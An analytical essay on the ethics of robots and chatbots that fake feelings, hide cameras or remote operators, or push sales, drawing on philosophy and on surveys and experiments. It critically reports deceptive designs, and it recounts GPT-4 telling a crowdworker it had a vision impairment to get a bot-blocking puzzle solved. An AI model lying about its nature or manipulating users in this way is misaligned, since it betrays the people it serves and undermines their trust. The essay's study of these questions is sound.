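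Children also learn the words "I missed you" from other people, as a defender of Danaher could point out, but a baby cries when its mother leaves long before it can copy a sentence, so the words later join behaviour that nobody taught. The defender might then look for evidence in what a robot does apart from talking. ELLA's smile is not independent evidence, because the same model chooses both the smile and the words. The evidence would be stronger if a robot gave up something its makers had built it to seek, such as longer conversations, for its user's sake. Even then, we would want to know whether its makers had also trained it to do that.

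The gaming problem does not show that language models feel nothing. A model's denial of feelings is no better evidence than its claim to have them, since developers can train or instruct it to say either. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA had become a sentient person, and he published conversations with it as evidence. According to *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023), some commentators thought the conversations showed instead that people would become increasingly confused about what such systems are.

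Nyholm et al. also point out that a human speaker has plans and can take on obligations. Between people, "I missed you" reports a feeling and also suggests that the speaker will be glad to see the listener again and might make some effort to do so. A robot's maker can shut down the service the robot depends on, whatever the robot has said.

These points support a more modest complaint than Turkle's. If a woman takes the words "I missed you" as good evidence that her robot missed her, she is wrong about the evidence. A maker that relies on this mistake misleads her, even if nobody knows for certain whether the robot has feelings.

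### Does a display of feeling have to be true?

Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel think critics such as Turkle have the wrong picture of emotion. In that picture, which they trace to Descartes, an emotion is a private event inside a person, and her facial expression is false if she doesn't have the emotion it shows. A robot has no such inner events, so its smile must be false. In *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* (2018), they prefer a view they trace to Hobbes, in which emotional expressions help people coordinate. One person's alarm makes another ready to run before either has thought about the other's state of mind. A robot's smile can affect its user in the same direct way, without her having to believe anything false.

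Damiano and Dumouchel give the example of a friend who lends you a jigsaw and warns you that it is "a bit temperamental". He is telling you to handle the tool with care, and does not believe that it has moods. They also complain that a general charge of deception does not separate good projects from bad ones. It applies equally to a robot that helps autistic children develop social skills and a sex robot with a "rape option", although the first is meant to help a vulnerable person and the second makes rape seem banal.

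This account explains well why people respond to machines they do not believe have feelings, but it is less useful for judging the machines. A smile that keeps a lonely man talking to his robot until midnight coordinates the two of them very well, but it may not be good for him. Under Danaher's theory, we can at least say that he is mistaken if the robot's other behaviour contradicts the smile.

*How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) begins with the software designer Bruce Tognazzini's 1993 argument that interface designers resemble stage magicians, who may create any illusion on stage as long as they do not claim to be supernatural outside the theatre. Coeckelbergh thinks this comparison treats the audience as too passive. The owner of a companion robot talks to it and makes it part of her day, so she and the designer stage the performance together, and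 the robot and the company that wants her data also take part. She experiences the robot as having emotions while the performance succeeds. The performance fails when she or someone watching says that the emotions are not real.

Coeckelbergh treats a robot's apparent feelings as a problem of performance rather than deception. The performance need not matter if everyone knows it is a show, but it does matter if someone claims that the machine has emotions. We therefore still have to ask what the audience knew and whether anyone made a false claim, which brings back much of the distinction he wanted to avoid. People also do not always join the performance willingly. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* points out that they often do not notice how the machine is affecting them.

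Both views suit a healthy adult better than a person with dementia or a small child. Damiano and Dumouchel can explain part of what happens in these cases. A patient may relax at Paro's cooing without believing anything about the robot, just as very young infants coordinate with other people without attributing beliefs to them. But Damiano and Dumouchel concede that such responses often lead to beliefs, which may be false. A healthy adult who catches herself thinking that her robot is sad can correct the thought. A person with dementia who takes a doll for a baby has a false belief that she may be unable to correct, even if her first response to the doll didn't depend on one.

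Coeckelbergh's idea of a shared performance requires the user to know, at least roughly, that it is a performance. A child who pretends to give her teddy bear a cup of tea usually knows that the cup is empty, but Andrew, who thought that ELLA did not want to talk to him, does not seem to have been pretending. Coeckelbergh himself asks whether it is good for young children to become involved in a story of companionship with a robot. To answer him, or to apply the Sharkeys' test, we would need to know what happens to the children.

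### Four levels of pretence

Babel and colleagues accept that human-like design misleads people to some degree and ask how much of it a particular use can justify. They sort machines by the claims made through the machines' words, looks or behaviour. The three claims, each building on the one before, are human-likeness, agency (goals that the machine pursues by itself) and selfhood (a lasting identity with emotions and desires).

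| Level | What the machine claims | Example | Justification needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing human | A vacuum cleaner that does not speak | No special reason, though owners may still give it a name |
| 1: transparent | Human likeness, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that says "Remember, I am just a robot" | An ordinary practical purpose; this should be the standard for most uses |
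| 2: implicit | Human likeness and agency, without correction | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you! Keep going!" | A strong reason not to correct the user, such as better learning or health |
| 3: explicit | Selfhood as well | A robot that tells a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die" | Absolute necessity, as when a life is at risk, perhaps only until a human can help |

By this standard, a care robot that says "I missed you" is at Level 3, and its maker's wish for longer conversations is far from enough to justify saying this. Babel and colleagues also put the chatbot Replika at Level 3, because it tells users that it loves and misses them. They consider it debatable whether relief from loneliness could justify this, given the risks of attachment and addiction.

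Designers have a reason to make a robot seem to feel more than it needs to. In an experiment that Babel and colleagues describe, a small humanoid robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. It had more influence when it said it would be happy if they used its guess than when it cited its computer vision system.

A single sentence can change a machine's level. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" moves from Level 0 to Level 3, then drops to Level 1 if it adds that it was joking and cannot really love things. The framework also gives Level 3 to a cleaning robot that asked people to leave a kitchen and joked that it would like to party with them afterwards. Because the levels depend on what a machine claims, a joke that few people would believe gets the same level as a declaration of love that a lonely user takes seriously. Designers who use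 the framework should therefore also consider who is likely to believe the claim and what that person might do as a result.

Babel and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether AI could be sentient, but they also call Level 3 deceptive because they hold that machines cannot currently have emotions or intentions. Danaher would not accept that reason alone as enough to make a robot's claim to an emotion false. We can drop the premise if we define Level 3 as covering claims that the maker has no good evidence for. Level 1 would need a similar change. "I am just a robot" is plainly true, but "I cannot really love things" is a claim about the machine's inner life, and a language model producing that sentence does not make it more likely to be true.

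The framework also requires informed consent at every level. Babel and colleagues want more than a clause in a user agreement, and suggest a conversation in which the robot explains its aims, methods and risks. This would be hard to arrange where the pretence is greatest. A person in a suicidal crisis cannot first discuss how the robot may persuade him, so he would have to agree in advance. They also describe a robot that tells a chemotherapy patient it will be "very upset" if she skips her medicine. The words may lose their effect if she remembers agreeing to this tactic, but if she has forgotten, she is no longer informed.

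A guardian would have to consent on a child's behalf. Someone must then decide when and how to tell the child that the machine is not a person, which Babel and colleagues call the "Santa Claus AI" problem. A child will eventually understand the explanation, but a person with dementia may forget it within hours, so her guardian may be agreeing to a deception that nobody can later correct.

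## What is wrong with a robot that hides what it can do?

A person may know that her robot has no feelings and still wrongly believe that it has stopped watching her. The standard example, a robot with averted eyes and a hidden camera, comes from Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues' *Averting Robot Eyes* (2017).

*Block that metaphor* (Grossman, 2018) uses examples to explain three kinds of privacy problem that Kaminski and colleagues expect home robots to cause. Data problems are worse with robots than with smart speakers because a robot can move around and build up a picture of the whole house. Boundary problems arise when people cannot protect themselves from an ability because they do not know the robot has it. The averted eyes are one example, and heat sensors that work through walls are another. Social problems arise when a robot's human-like manner leads people to disclose more than they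 would if they understood the situation.

### Why people trust a turned head

People use a robot's eyes to judge what it can see. An interviewee in Xconomy's *The Future of Human-Robot Interaction* (2016) found robots' cameras less worrying than other cameras in the home, partly because people can more easily remember they are there. Someone who wants to eat a donut in secret can hide it from the robot's eyes, but this works only if the robot has no other camera.

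Eyes can affect how people behave even when no one is watching through them. In a laboratory experiment in *Engineering Human Cooperation*, participants decided how much to contribute to a shared pot. Half of them had pictures on their computer screens of Kismet, a robot with human-looking eyes but an otherwise obviously mechanical face, and they contributed 29% more than the others. The experiment only compared screens with and without Kismet, so it doesn't show how people behave when a robot looks away. But if people judge their privacy partly by whether eyes are pointing at them, a robot that looks away while still able to see them makes them think they have more privacy than they do.

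Leong and Selinger (2019), in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, develop this into an account of dishonest anthropomorphism. They draw on theories of how people manage their privacy boundaries, and classify misleading human-like cues by type and by the harm each can cause. As Danaher summarises their reasoning, human-like features automatically lead us to expect a machine to have human abilities and limits. A person who turns her head away can no longer see us, but a robot may have a second camera or see in infrared. Someone who wants to spy on or manipulate people can exploit this difference. Leong and Selinger therefore want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and where they do not work as a human would.

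### The argument that it is betrayal

Danaher thinks "deception" is too weak a word when the robot is a companion. He takes his account of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thick relations from thin ones. Buying something from a stranger is a thin relation, limited in scope and duration and covered by a few basic moral and legal rules. Family and friendship are thick relations, in which people share a history, feel that they belong together and find meaning in what they have shared. Margalit calls this the "glue". People in thick relations owe each other loyalty, so they must protect each other's interests and not work against them.

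Betrayal dissolves the glue by giving someone good reason to reconsider what the relationship meant. It usually involves a third party, as an affair does. One partner keeps sending signals of closeness while acting against the relationship with somebody else. Danaher applies this to robots in four steps:

1. Thick relations carry duties of loyalty that thin relations lack.
2. Some relations between people and robots are thick. Companies market robots as friends and carers, and a robot that shares someone's days, laughs with her and helps her can create the same glue.
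3. A robot that hides an ability in order to act against its user's interests breaks this loyalty.
4. The concealment is therefore a betrayal, and reasons that might excuse it in a thin relation do not easily excuse it here.

The fourth step is meant to justify special protection. A robot barista that secretly films its customers has only a thin relationship with them, and its duties come largely from contracts and user agreements. Other moral considerations can override those duties fairly easily. Danaher thinks a company could hardly justify hidden recording for marketing by appealing to the greater good. A government trying to prevent a terrorist attack might have a better case, although the usual objections to surveillance would still apply. If the hidden camera is in a companion robot, even the government would need a stronger reason, just as most of us would to inform on a friend rather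 than a stranger.

Some experiments suggest that people expect robots to follow a more utilitarian code than humans. Danaher argues that this does not release a robot from loyalty to its user, because the experiments used dilemmas about sacrificing one stranger to save several, which are very different from life with a companion. He is also arguing about what people ought to expect of robots, which the experiments did not measure.

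### Can a machine betray anyone?

Margalit suggests that only humans have thick relations. Coggins (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about friendship from a close reading of the sociologist Erving Goffman and others who studied everyday life. Coggins argues that friends must communicate honestly about their own biographies, which a robot cannot do. If these objections are right, the second step fails.

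Danaher answers that, on his behaviourist view, a robot can be a genuine friend. He adds that critics who consider all such friendships fake cannot easily explain why spying by a companion robot is especially bad. But they can explain it as an abuse of trust, which can be real even when the friendship is fake. A confidence trickster who befriends a widow to read her bank statements is never her friend, yet he treats her worse than a burglar who reads the same papers, because he uses her trust to get in. A woman who undresses in front of a robot because it has turned its head also trusts it, so we can condemn the deception without deciding whether a machine can be a friend.

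In the case of the trickster, the wrongdoer is a person. A person also decided to give the robot a hidden camera, and if a robot is like a costume that its designer wears, as Sætra suggests, the designer would be to blame. Danaher is less clear about the designer's position. He insists that makers of companion robots must not escape the duties of loyalty, but he also says that a robot may not deceive its user on the maker's behalf, because the maker is outside the relationship. Someone who bribes your friend to spy on you corrupts the friendship, but it is your friend who betrays you. If a robot cannot be disloyal, and its maker was never in the relationship, there is no one who could have committed the betrayal.

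Danaher mentions an alternative that avoids this problem. Lawyers, trustees and some other professionals already owe their clients a legal duty of loyalty, called a fiduciary duty, whether or not the clients like them. A company that sells a robot as a carer could owe the same duty to the person the robot looks after. Danaher hesitates because such duties now cover only a narrow range of professional relationships, and because relying on them would overlook the benefits of welcoming robots into thick relations. The narrow coverage is a reason to extend the duties, and the overlooked benefits will trouble only people who already believe in them. The fiduciary argument seems stronger for protecting users because it requires no view about robot friendship.

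Another proposal is to focus on abuse instead of honesty. Grossman reports that when legal scholars discussed a draft by Leong and Selinger, one suggestion was that this might be better, since laws already bar unfair and deceptive practices and all interface design nudges people in some way. Hartzog's *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* likewise treats household robots as a source of familiar consumer problems such as fraud and loss of privacy. Targeting abuse has the practical advantage of using existing laws, but it might miss a recording that nobody has misused yet, even though the woman in it would have closed the door if she had known.

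### A person behind the robot

Danaher's "Cyrano de Bergerac" question, about whose motives a robot's signals serve, applies almost literally when another person is controlling the robot. In Edmond Rostand's play, Roxane learns too late that the man she fell in love with did not write his own letters. A robot's user may likewise be dealing with a hidden operator, whose motives could be benign or malicious.

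The best-known current example is NEO, a humanoid home robot that 1X offered for pre-order at $20,000, or $499 a month. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal test in October 2025, in which a voice told the reporter, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." The operator wore a virtual reality headset and moved NEO with hand controllers. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said he hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026 but would not promise something that did not yet work. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (July 2026), Mielnik still expected operators to steer NEO at first when it reached American homes at the end of the year, and noted doubts about its users' privacy.

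1X had told customers about this. Its order page explained that for complex tasks an "Expert" from the company "can remotely supervise" the robot's actions "at scheduled times". Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* adds that the owner chooses the times and can keep the robot out of parts of the home. "Supervise" is a mild word for moving the robot's arms and looking through its cameras, but a careful buyer could work out what it meant. She could also learn that the session serves the company as well as her, because the operator folds her laundry and the recording helps to train the company's AI. 1X itself describes the expert as helping NEO learn "while getting the job done". On this evidence, the arrangement does not deceive the owner about who is operating the robot.

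Other people in the house may know less. According to the product page that Token Runner quotes, owners can also pilot NEO themselves "from anywhere in the world" with a phone and a headset. A man on a business trip could watch his wife through the robot in their kitchen, and a daughter could listen to her mother's guests. If nobody announces the session, the robot appears to act by itself when it does not, which is superficial state deception, and it hides the person looking through it, which is hidden state deception. *Deception, Secrets, Children, and Robots* (Kory Westlund and Breazeal, 2015) describes studies that involved children telling secrets to robots and deception about a robot's agency. Combining the two would be serious, because a child could unknowingly tell a secret to an adult she has never met.

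Publicity gives people little help in guessing when someone else is in control. On 28 October 2026 Token Runner checked ten videos from six robot makers:

| What the video or the maker's page stated | Videos |
|---|---|
| The robot was acting autonomously | 3, all from Figure |
| Partly labelled | 1 |
| Nothing about autonomy | 5 |
| Not checked, because it had no captions | 1 |

Someone who has come to believe from unlabelled videos that humanoid robots work by themselves may not think to ask who else can see her living room through one. A missing label does not show that a person was controlling the robot in the video.

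### A companion that sells things

In 2011 the roboticist Matthias Scheutz warned that people form one-way emotional bonds with social robots, and that a company could exploit these bonds to sell its products. In one study, even toddlers bonded with a robot that spent five months in their day-care centre, though the study did not involve selling.

A robot can influence purchases without lying. Suppose it tells an older man that many people his age take a certain vitamin, which is true, and the robot's maker earns a commission on each bottle. Bridewell and Isaac would call this paltering, like the salesman's honest remark about the wheels. The man takes the remark as advice from something that knows him and seems to wish him well. The answer to Danaher's question here is the vitamin company and the robot's maker, and nothing the robot does would reveal this to him. A subscription also gives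 the maker an interest in keeping him attached to the robot, but he can at least see that charge on his bank statement.

Babel and colleagues cite the clearest reports of such pressure, which concern Replika, a companion with no body. Its users could see the price of an upgrade but could not easily tell whether a plea from their companion was also a sales technique. These reports do not show that home robots do the same, but a body might make the technique more effective. The interviewee in Xconomy thought people take "don't eat that cookie" more seriously from a robot because it is physically there.

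A commercial motive may be particularly easy to hide in health products. Grossman describes research in which Marijn Sax, Natalie Helberger and Nadine Bol argued that mobile health apps serve economic goals more than health, and often obscure this from users. A robot exercise coach could have the same business model. When it encouraged its user to keep going, she wouldn't know whether the advice was meant to benefit her health or the company's sales.

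### When hiding something is fair

Few people would want a robot that reveals everything. *"Robot Steganography"?* (2021) reviews arguments that robots need discretion, citing an owner who asks about his weight and would not welcome the answer "Yes, you are very fat". Users may also want a robot to keep things from other people. For example, it should not tell a visitor which medicines are in the bathroom. Danaher expects loyal robots to mislead outsiders at times, as a father might cover for a son who has committed petty vandalism.

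Hidden abilities can protect people too. *"Robot Steganography"?* mentions a system that detects lies from a speaker's eye movements, response times and eloquence. An older woman might be glad that her robot had this ability and hid it from a man at the door offering to repair a roof that didn't need repair. She would have good reason to object if the robot secretly used it on her. An honest neighbour could object as well, so catching fraudsters does not justify analysing and storing everything visitors say.

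Makers can also argue that a modern robot has too many sensors and functions for anyone to keep track of. Carli argues in *Social robotics and deception* that a user who does not understand what a robot can do has not given informed consent, but also warns that more information does not always make people more aware. A maker that does not mention the temperature sensor in a wheel motor has therefore deceived nobody. A reasonable rule would be to disclose an ability without being asked if ordinary users would not expect it and would behave differently if they knew about it. A heat sensor that works through the bathroom wall meets both conditions.

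The averted eyes go beyond omission, because the maker has added a movement that suggests something false. Removing that movement would demand no attention from the user.

### A fair signal

Kaminski and colleagues propose five principles for home robots. Three concern data: collect as little as possible, specify the purpose and limit the use. The other two, honest anthropomorphism and "dynamic feedback and participation", bear most directly on signals. In the standard case, honest anthropomorphism would mean that a robot turns its eyes away only when all its cameras have stopped. If the maker cannot guarantee this, the robot should not turn its eyes away.

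The rings around NEO's ears change colour when one of the company's operators connects, and the owner has to approve each session and can end it. This is much better than a gesture that means nothing, but a guest who has never read the instructions won't know what the colour means. The operator in the newspaper's test gave a clearer signal by saying who was there. A fair design could combine the two, with a spoken announcement when an operator connects and a light that stays on until the operator disconnects. The Robot Report says the company should be upfront about remote control and also protect its operators' anonymity. It can do both, because the announcement need not include a name.

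Recording needs a separate signal, because a robot can record when nobody is watching live, and a person can watch without recording. The signal should cover microphones as well as cameras. It would be more trustworthy if its light shared a circuit with the sensor, so that a software update could not turn off the light and leave the sensor running.

People have to keep checking even a good signal, which is tiresome in their own bedroom and may be impossible for someone with dementia. Focus groups described in HRI Value Compass' *Privacy* suggest that people may need guaranteed private moments without a robot, even if they can deactivate it. A robot that leaves the room when asked, and lets its owner shut the door behind it, gives a signal the owner can understand without instructions.

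## Do people object to robot deception, and does disclosure prevent it?

Danaher considers it far more serious for a robot to hide an ability than to fake a feeling, and ordinary people seem to agree. They also approve of some lies that robots tell, so they do not object to deception as such.

### A lie, a camera and a sore back

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) recruited 498 people online and gave each one of three short stories, written to match Danaher's three forms of deception. In the external state story, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her care robot when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, but the robot tells her he will be home soon. In the hidden state story, Alex rents a house through a home-sharing app. The robot housekeeper seems able only to clean, but it is recording video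 without Alex's knowledge. In the superficial state story, a shop robot that cannot have feelings helps its co-worker Anita carry a couch and says "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow". Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to help.

Participants rated the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100 and their approval of its behaviour from −100 to +100.

| Story | Answered "yes, deceptive" | Average deceptiveness | Average approval |
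|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria (external state) | 55% | 62.4 | +22.7 |
| Recording of Alex (hidden state) | 73% | 78.3 | −74.6 |
| Complaint to Anita (superficial state) | 55% | 60.4 | −39.3 |

People found the lie to Maria and the complaint to Anita about equally deceptive, but their approval of the two differed by 62 points. The choice of story accounted for about 35% of the variation in approval and only 6% of the variation in perceived deceptiveness. Like the Sharkeys, most participants did not use "deceptive" to mean "wrong". Rosero and colleagues had also expected more people to be unsure about the sore robot, because philosophers disagree about such cases, but 38 people were unsure whether it was deceptive, the same number as for the robot that lied to Maria.

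The reasons people offered help explain the ratings. Asked how they would justify the robot's behaviour, 98 of the 169 people who read about Maria said it spared her feelings or prevented harm, and only ten said nothing could justify it. Of the 161 who read about Alex, 38 suggested the robot was checking its cleaning or guarding against crime, while 58 said nothing could justify the recording. Those who read about Anita were more evenly split, with 44 thinking the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues and 38 thinking its behaviour unjustifiable.

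The researchers also asked whether anyone besides the robot had engaged in deception. In the camera story, 129 of the 161 readers named someone, usually the owner or manager of the house. In each of the other stories, about three quarters of readers named nobody but the robot. Anita's story opens with researchers putting the robot in her shop to form bonds with the staff, yet only one person blamed the researchers in the story. People readily look for a person behind a camera but may not do so when a robot makes a friendly or plaintive remark. When a companion robot says it missed them, many users may therefore never ask Danaher's question about whose motives the signal serves.

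These ratings cannot show that the form of deception matters by itself, because each form appeared in only one setting. The lie comforts Maria, the recording serves the owner against the guest's interests, and the complaint leaves another employee carrying the couch. People may simply have approved of deception that helps the person deceived. To find out, researchers would need stories in which, for example, a robot secretly films Maria to detect falls, or lies to Alex about a broken boiler. The housekeeping robot also never averts its eyes, so the story tests silence about a camera rather than the false gesture that Danaher discusses. When asked which behaviour they had been judging, only 60% to 72% of participants, depending on the story, explicitly named the intended one.

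A real case suggests that people dislike hidden recording outside stories too. Rosero and colleagues cite an MIT Technology Review report on robot vacuum cleaners that iRobot was testing in homes. The robots photographed people, including young children and people using the toilet, and some of the pictures ended up in social media groups. iRobot said that the people had agreed to the recording.

### When the deception helps or entertains

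Experiments with working robots give further reason to suspect that people care about who benefits. *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025) reviewed 16 studies from 2010 to 2023, with a total of 2,663 participants. In one, by Katie Winkle and colleagues, an exercise robot said it was pleased and excited to work with its partner. Most participants thought the robot was either acceptably deceptive or not deceptive at all, often because it was so plainly a machine. In a second experiment, people did more repetitions with robots that used human-like speech than with a socially neutral one. The shop robot also faked an inner state, but people judged it much more harshly. The two studies used different measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

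How a robot deceives also affects whether people think it meant to. Elaine Short and colleagues had students play rock-paper-scissors against a robot that sometimes cheated. Students described the robot as wanting to win when it changed its hand after seeing theirs, but tended to assume a mistake when it only announced the wrong result. People may also assume that a language model's false statements are mistakes, even when a company has a reason to leave them uncorrected.

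Most of the reviewed experiments that measured trust found that deception reduced it. In a trust game, people gave fewer tokens to a robot that had blamed them for its own error. In a driving simulation, trust fell after people learned that their robot assistant had lied about police on the road, whichever apology the robot offered. But students who learned that a robot had secretly evened out the wins in a game were no less willing to play again. Esposito and colleagues did not combine the results into an overall estimate because the studies measured such different outcomes. One study supplied 1,565 of the participants.

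The trade-off between fun and trust is clearest in an experiment with a robot arm that does not speak. Turkish ice cream sellers hold out a cone on a long rod and snatch it away several times before the customer gets it. For *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built an arm that did this with an imitation cone on a 55-centimetre rod. It had five tricks, including bouncing the cone from side to side and sweeping it away in a large arc as a hand came close. The team analysed data from 90 of 91 participants because equipment failed for one. Each person received the cone once directly and once with tricks, in random order and without warning about the tricks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to a short, medium or long version of the routine.

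The effect sizes below are partial eta squared, which estimates the share of variation in a rating that the type of handover accounts for, after excluding variation due to other factors. Kim and colleagues treat 0.14 as large.

| Rating | Change with tricks | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Higher | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Higher | 0.42 |
| Robot's competence | Higher | 0.06 |
| Robot's reliability | Lower | 0.50 |
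| Robot's transparency | Lower | 0.36 |
| Robot's benevolence | Lower | 0.27 |
| Robot's ethics | Lower | 0.15 |
| Perceived safety | Lower | 0.50 |
| Participant's own competence | Lower | 0.62 |

The length of the routine did not significantly affect these ratings. People who saw the longest version were willing to pay more for an ice cream after the tricks than after the direct handover ($9.87 against $4.59), but this difference did not appear across the whole sample.

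The experiment establishes that people can enjoy a robot's trick and trust the robot less because of it, at least for a few minutes. Deception may not have caused the whole fall in perceived safety, because the teasing robot also swung a rod quickly near people's hands, and the robot in the other handover did not. A useful comparison would be a robot that swung the rod just as fast but announced each movement. Losing some trust in return for enjoyment may still be worthwhile at an ice cream stand, but it would not be in a care home where residents rely on a robot to tell them which pills to take.

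To limit the loss of trust, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues suggest in *RoboLeaks* that a robot telling a well-meant lie could also show seemingly involuntary signs of lying, as people sometimes do. They have proposed a classroom game to test the idea. But people are poor at reading such signs in one another, and if Maria did notice that her robot was lying about her husband, the lie would no longer comfort her.

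### Would a language model lie in the same cases?

A robot with a language model may tell a lie that nobody scripted, so it matters whether models and people agree about when lying is acceptable. In *What Should a Robot Do?*, Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024) asked 82 people and six language models available in 2023 about four hypothetical cases. The two dangerous cases were helping an older adult sort pills and teaching a child to swim. The other two were games, one with an older adult and one with a child.

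People and models almost always opposed lying in the dangerous cases. In the games, people were more willing to let the robot play badly on purpose, particularly if its opponent was frustrated, whereas most of the models recommended fair play. In the older adult's game, 39% of people gave explanations that would always allow the robot to lie, and another 32% thought it depended on the circumstances. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, came closest to the human majority, differing only when it recommended that the robot lose on purpose after a child made a poor move. Most people opposed this, with 54% against it when the child was calm and 52% when the child was frustrated.

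With majorities that small, a model that departs from "human judgment" may be disagreeing with barely half the people in the survey. The researchers also tested each model on each case only once, and all six models are now several generations old. Rogers and colleagues worry that a robot too strict about harmless pretence could put people off, though they accept that strictness may make it safer. For a companion robot, being too strict seems better than being too lenient, because an owner can tell a strict robot to go easy on her at cards but cannot easily discover which of a lenient robot's statements are kind lies.

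A model's behavior may also differ from its recommendations. Rogers and colleagues recount an OpenAI test in which GPT-4 asked a worker on a crowdsourcing site to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

### What disclosure can change

Disclosure, telling a user that she is talking to a machine, would have corrected that worker's mistake. Some places, including New York and California, now require chatbots to repeat this disclosure regularly. But a user who knows she is talking to a machine can still believe that it cares about her, and even if she stops believing that, she can still feel comforted when it greets her. A disclosure that corrects one belief may not change the other belief or the feeling.

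Disclosure works best at correcting the belief that a machine is human. In an early experiment with software rather than robots, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated game in which both players did well if they cooperated but each could gain by cheating. Programs that people took for humans won more cooperation than real humans did, but lost this advantage when players knew they were programs. Disclosure changed people's behaviour because it told them something new. It also reduced cooperation, which gives companies a reason not to disclose.

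Most social robots are visibly not people. A woman with a talking lamp on her table learns little from being told that it is not a person. For a remotely controlled robot such as NEO, the useful disclosure is that a human is operating it.

### Telling children that a robot does not care

Most experiments on whether disclosure changes the belief that a robot cares involve children. In the earlier ones, disclosure had little effect. Children still felt companionship with a robot after adults explained its technology and let them control it, and others attributed feelings and free will to a robot after watching someone program it. Children can believe both that people built a robot and that it has a mind, so telling them it is a machine does not tell them whether it likes them.

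van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, therefore told children directly what the robot lacked. In their experiment, 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid that played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. Half the children heard that Nao lacked human capacities such as emotion and self-consciousness, or that someone had put its story into its computer beforehand. The others heard unrelated remarks, for example about dragons and wizards in fairy tales. The robot said exactly the same things to both groups.

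Children who heard about the robot's limits saw it as less alive, less human-like and less similar to themselves. They also trusted it less, but felt just as close to it. Van Straten and colleagues define trust as a belief in someone's benevolence and honesty, and closeness as a feeling of connectedness, so the results fit the idea that information corrects beliefs more easily than it changes feelings.

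Two later experiments complicate that explanation. In *The wizard and I* (2022), van Straten, Peter and Kühne varied whether children knew a person was operating the Nao robot and whether the robot described itself. In *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot told children it was a machine without human psychological capacities.

| Experiment | Children | Who or what gave the information | Closeness | Trust |
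|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Straten and colleagues (2020) | 144, aged 8–9 | The experimenter, in 14 remarks | No change | Fell |
| *The wizard and I* | 168, aged 7–10 | The robot's self-description, or openness about its operator | No change | No change |
| *Transparent robots* | 276, aged 8–10 | The robot | Fell | Fell |

In the largest experiment, disclosure weakened the feeling as well as the belief, partly because children attributed fewer human traits to the robot. This experiment may have found an effect that the others did not because a statement from the robot is more persuasive than one from an adult who keeps interrupting, or because its larger sample could reveal a smaller effect. *The wizard and I* shows that openness about an operator is no substitute for this kind of disclosure. Children who knew about the operator thought the robot less autonomous and less human-like, but felt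 just as close to it.

All these children met a robot for research, so the results are weak evidence about children who have had one at home for a year. Van Straten and colleagues also excluded three children with autism from their main analysis, because autism can affect both friendships and the tendency to see objects as human-like. Yet therapists use Nao with autistic children, and *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) warns that long contact with such a robot may give a child the impression of a relationship that the robot cannot form.

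### Why the feeling can survive the facts

Emotional responses to a robot may persist even when people know it is a machine, just as two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Sætra calls this partial deception, while Damiano and Dumouchel would not call it deception at all. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in a review of the ethics of human-like chatbots, describe the same pattern in research on computers and other media. They also cite a meta-analysis in which human-like cues in text chatbots had only a small average effect on people's social responses, so these responses are not necessarily strong even though they persist.

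A feeling can also survive disclosure because it never depended on a mistake. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examines what people wrote about using chatbots for support. Many valued having somewhere safe to vent or organise their thoughts, and found the conversations emotionally significant even though they knew these were artificial. If someone feels better after putting a worry into words, her relief need not depend on believing that anything understood her. This weakens Sparrow's claim that people who love a robot must at some level be deceived about it. It also means that disclosure doesn't answer every objection, because a maker can still use an attachment that survives it to sell upgrades.

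### The dispute over reminders

One reason to repeat a disclosure is that people can know a fact without having it in mind. Someone three hours into a conversation about her divorce may well have stopped thinking about the notice she read when she signed up. An opinion article in Undark (2025) recommends frequent reminders that the system has clear limits during emotionally sensitive chatbot conversations, instead of a single notice.

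Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a February 2026 opinion paper that such reminders may fail or do harm. According to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they make three main points about people who knowingly seek out a chatbot:

- These people already know that it is not human, and become strongly attached anyway.
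- Many confide in it because it is not human and so will not judge or tease them. Confiding deepens attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond it was meant to weaken.
- A lonely person may feel more alone on hearing that her one source of support is not a person. In the worst case, the two researchers fear, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wishes to join the chatbot in its own reality.

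The first point has the best support, and it is a reason not to expect much from a bare "I am an AI". Reminders could still help, because people who are attached despite knowing the truth might be somewhat less attached if they heard it more often. The other two points are inferences from research on attachment, not results of a trial that sent reminders to only some users. One predicts that users will confide more and the other that they will be hurt, though each could be right about different people. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not want to abolish reminders, but they want research on when to send them, when to pause them and, as Michigan State University (2026) reports, how to phrase them.

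This dispute concerns chatbots, and the experiments with Nao do not settle it for robots. They do show that repeated information can reduce trust within minutes, which contradicts the strongest claim, that reminders change nothing. But the children in those experiments had no long relationship with Nao and did not rely on it for company. An isolated woman who has lived with a robot for four years might react quite differently, and hers is the case that worries Laestadius and Campos-Castillo.

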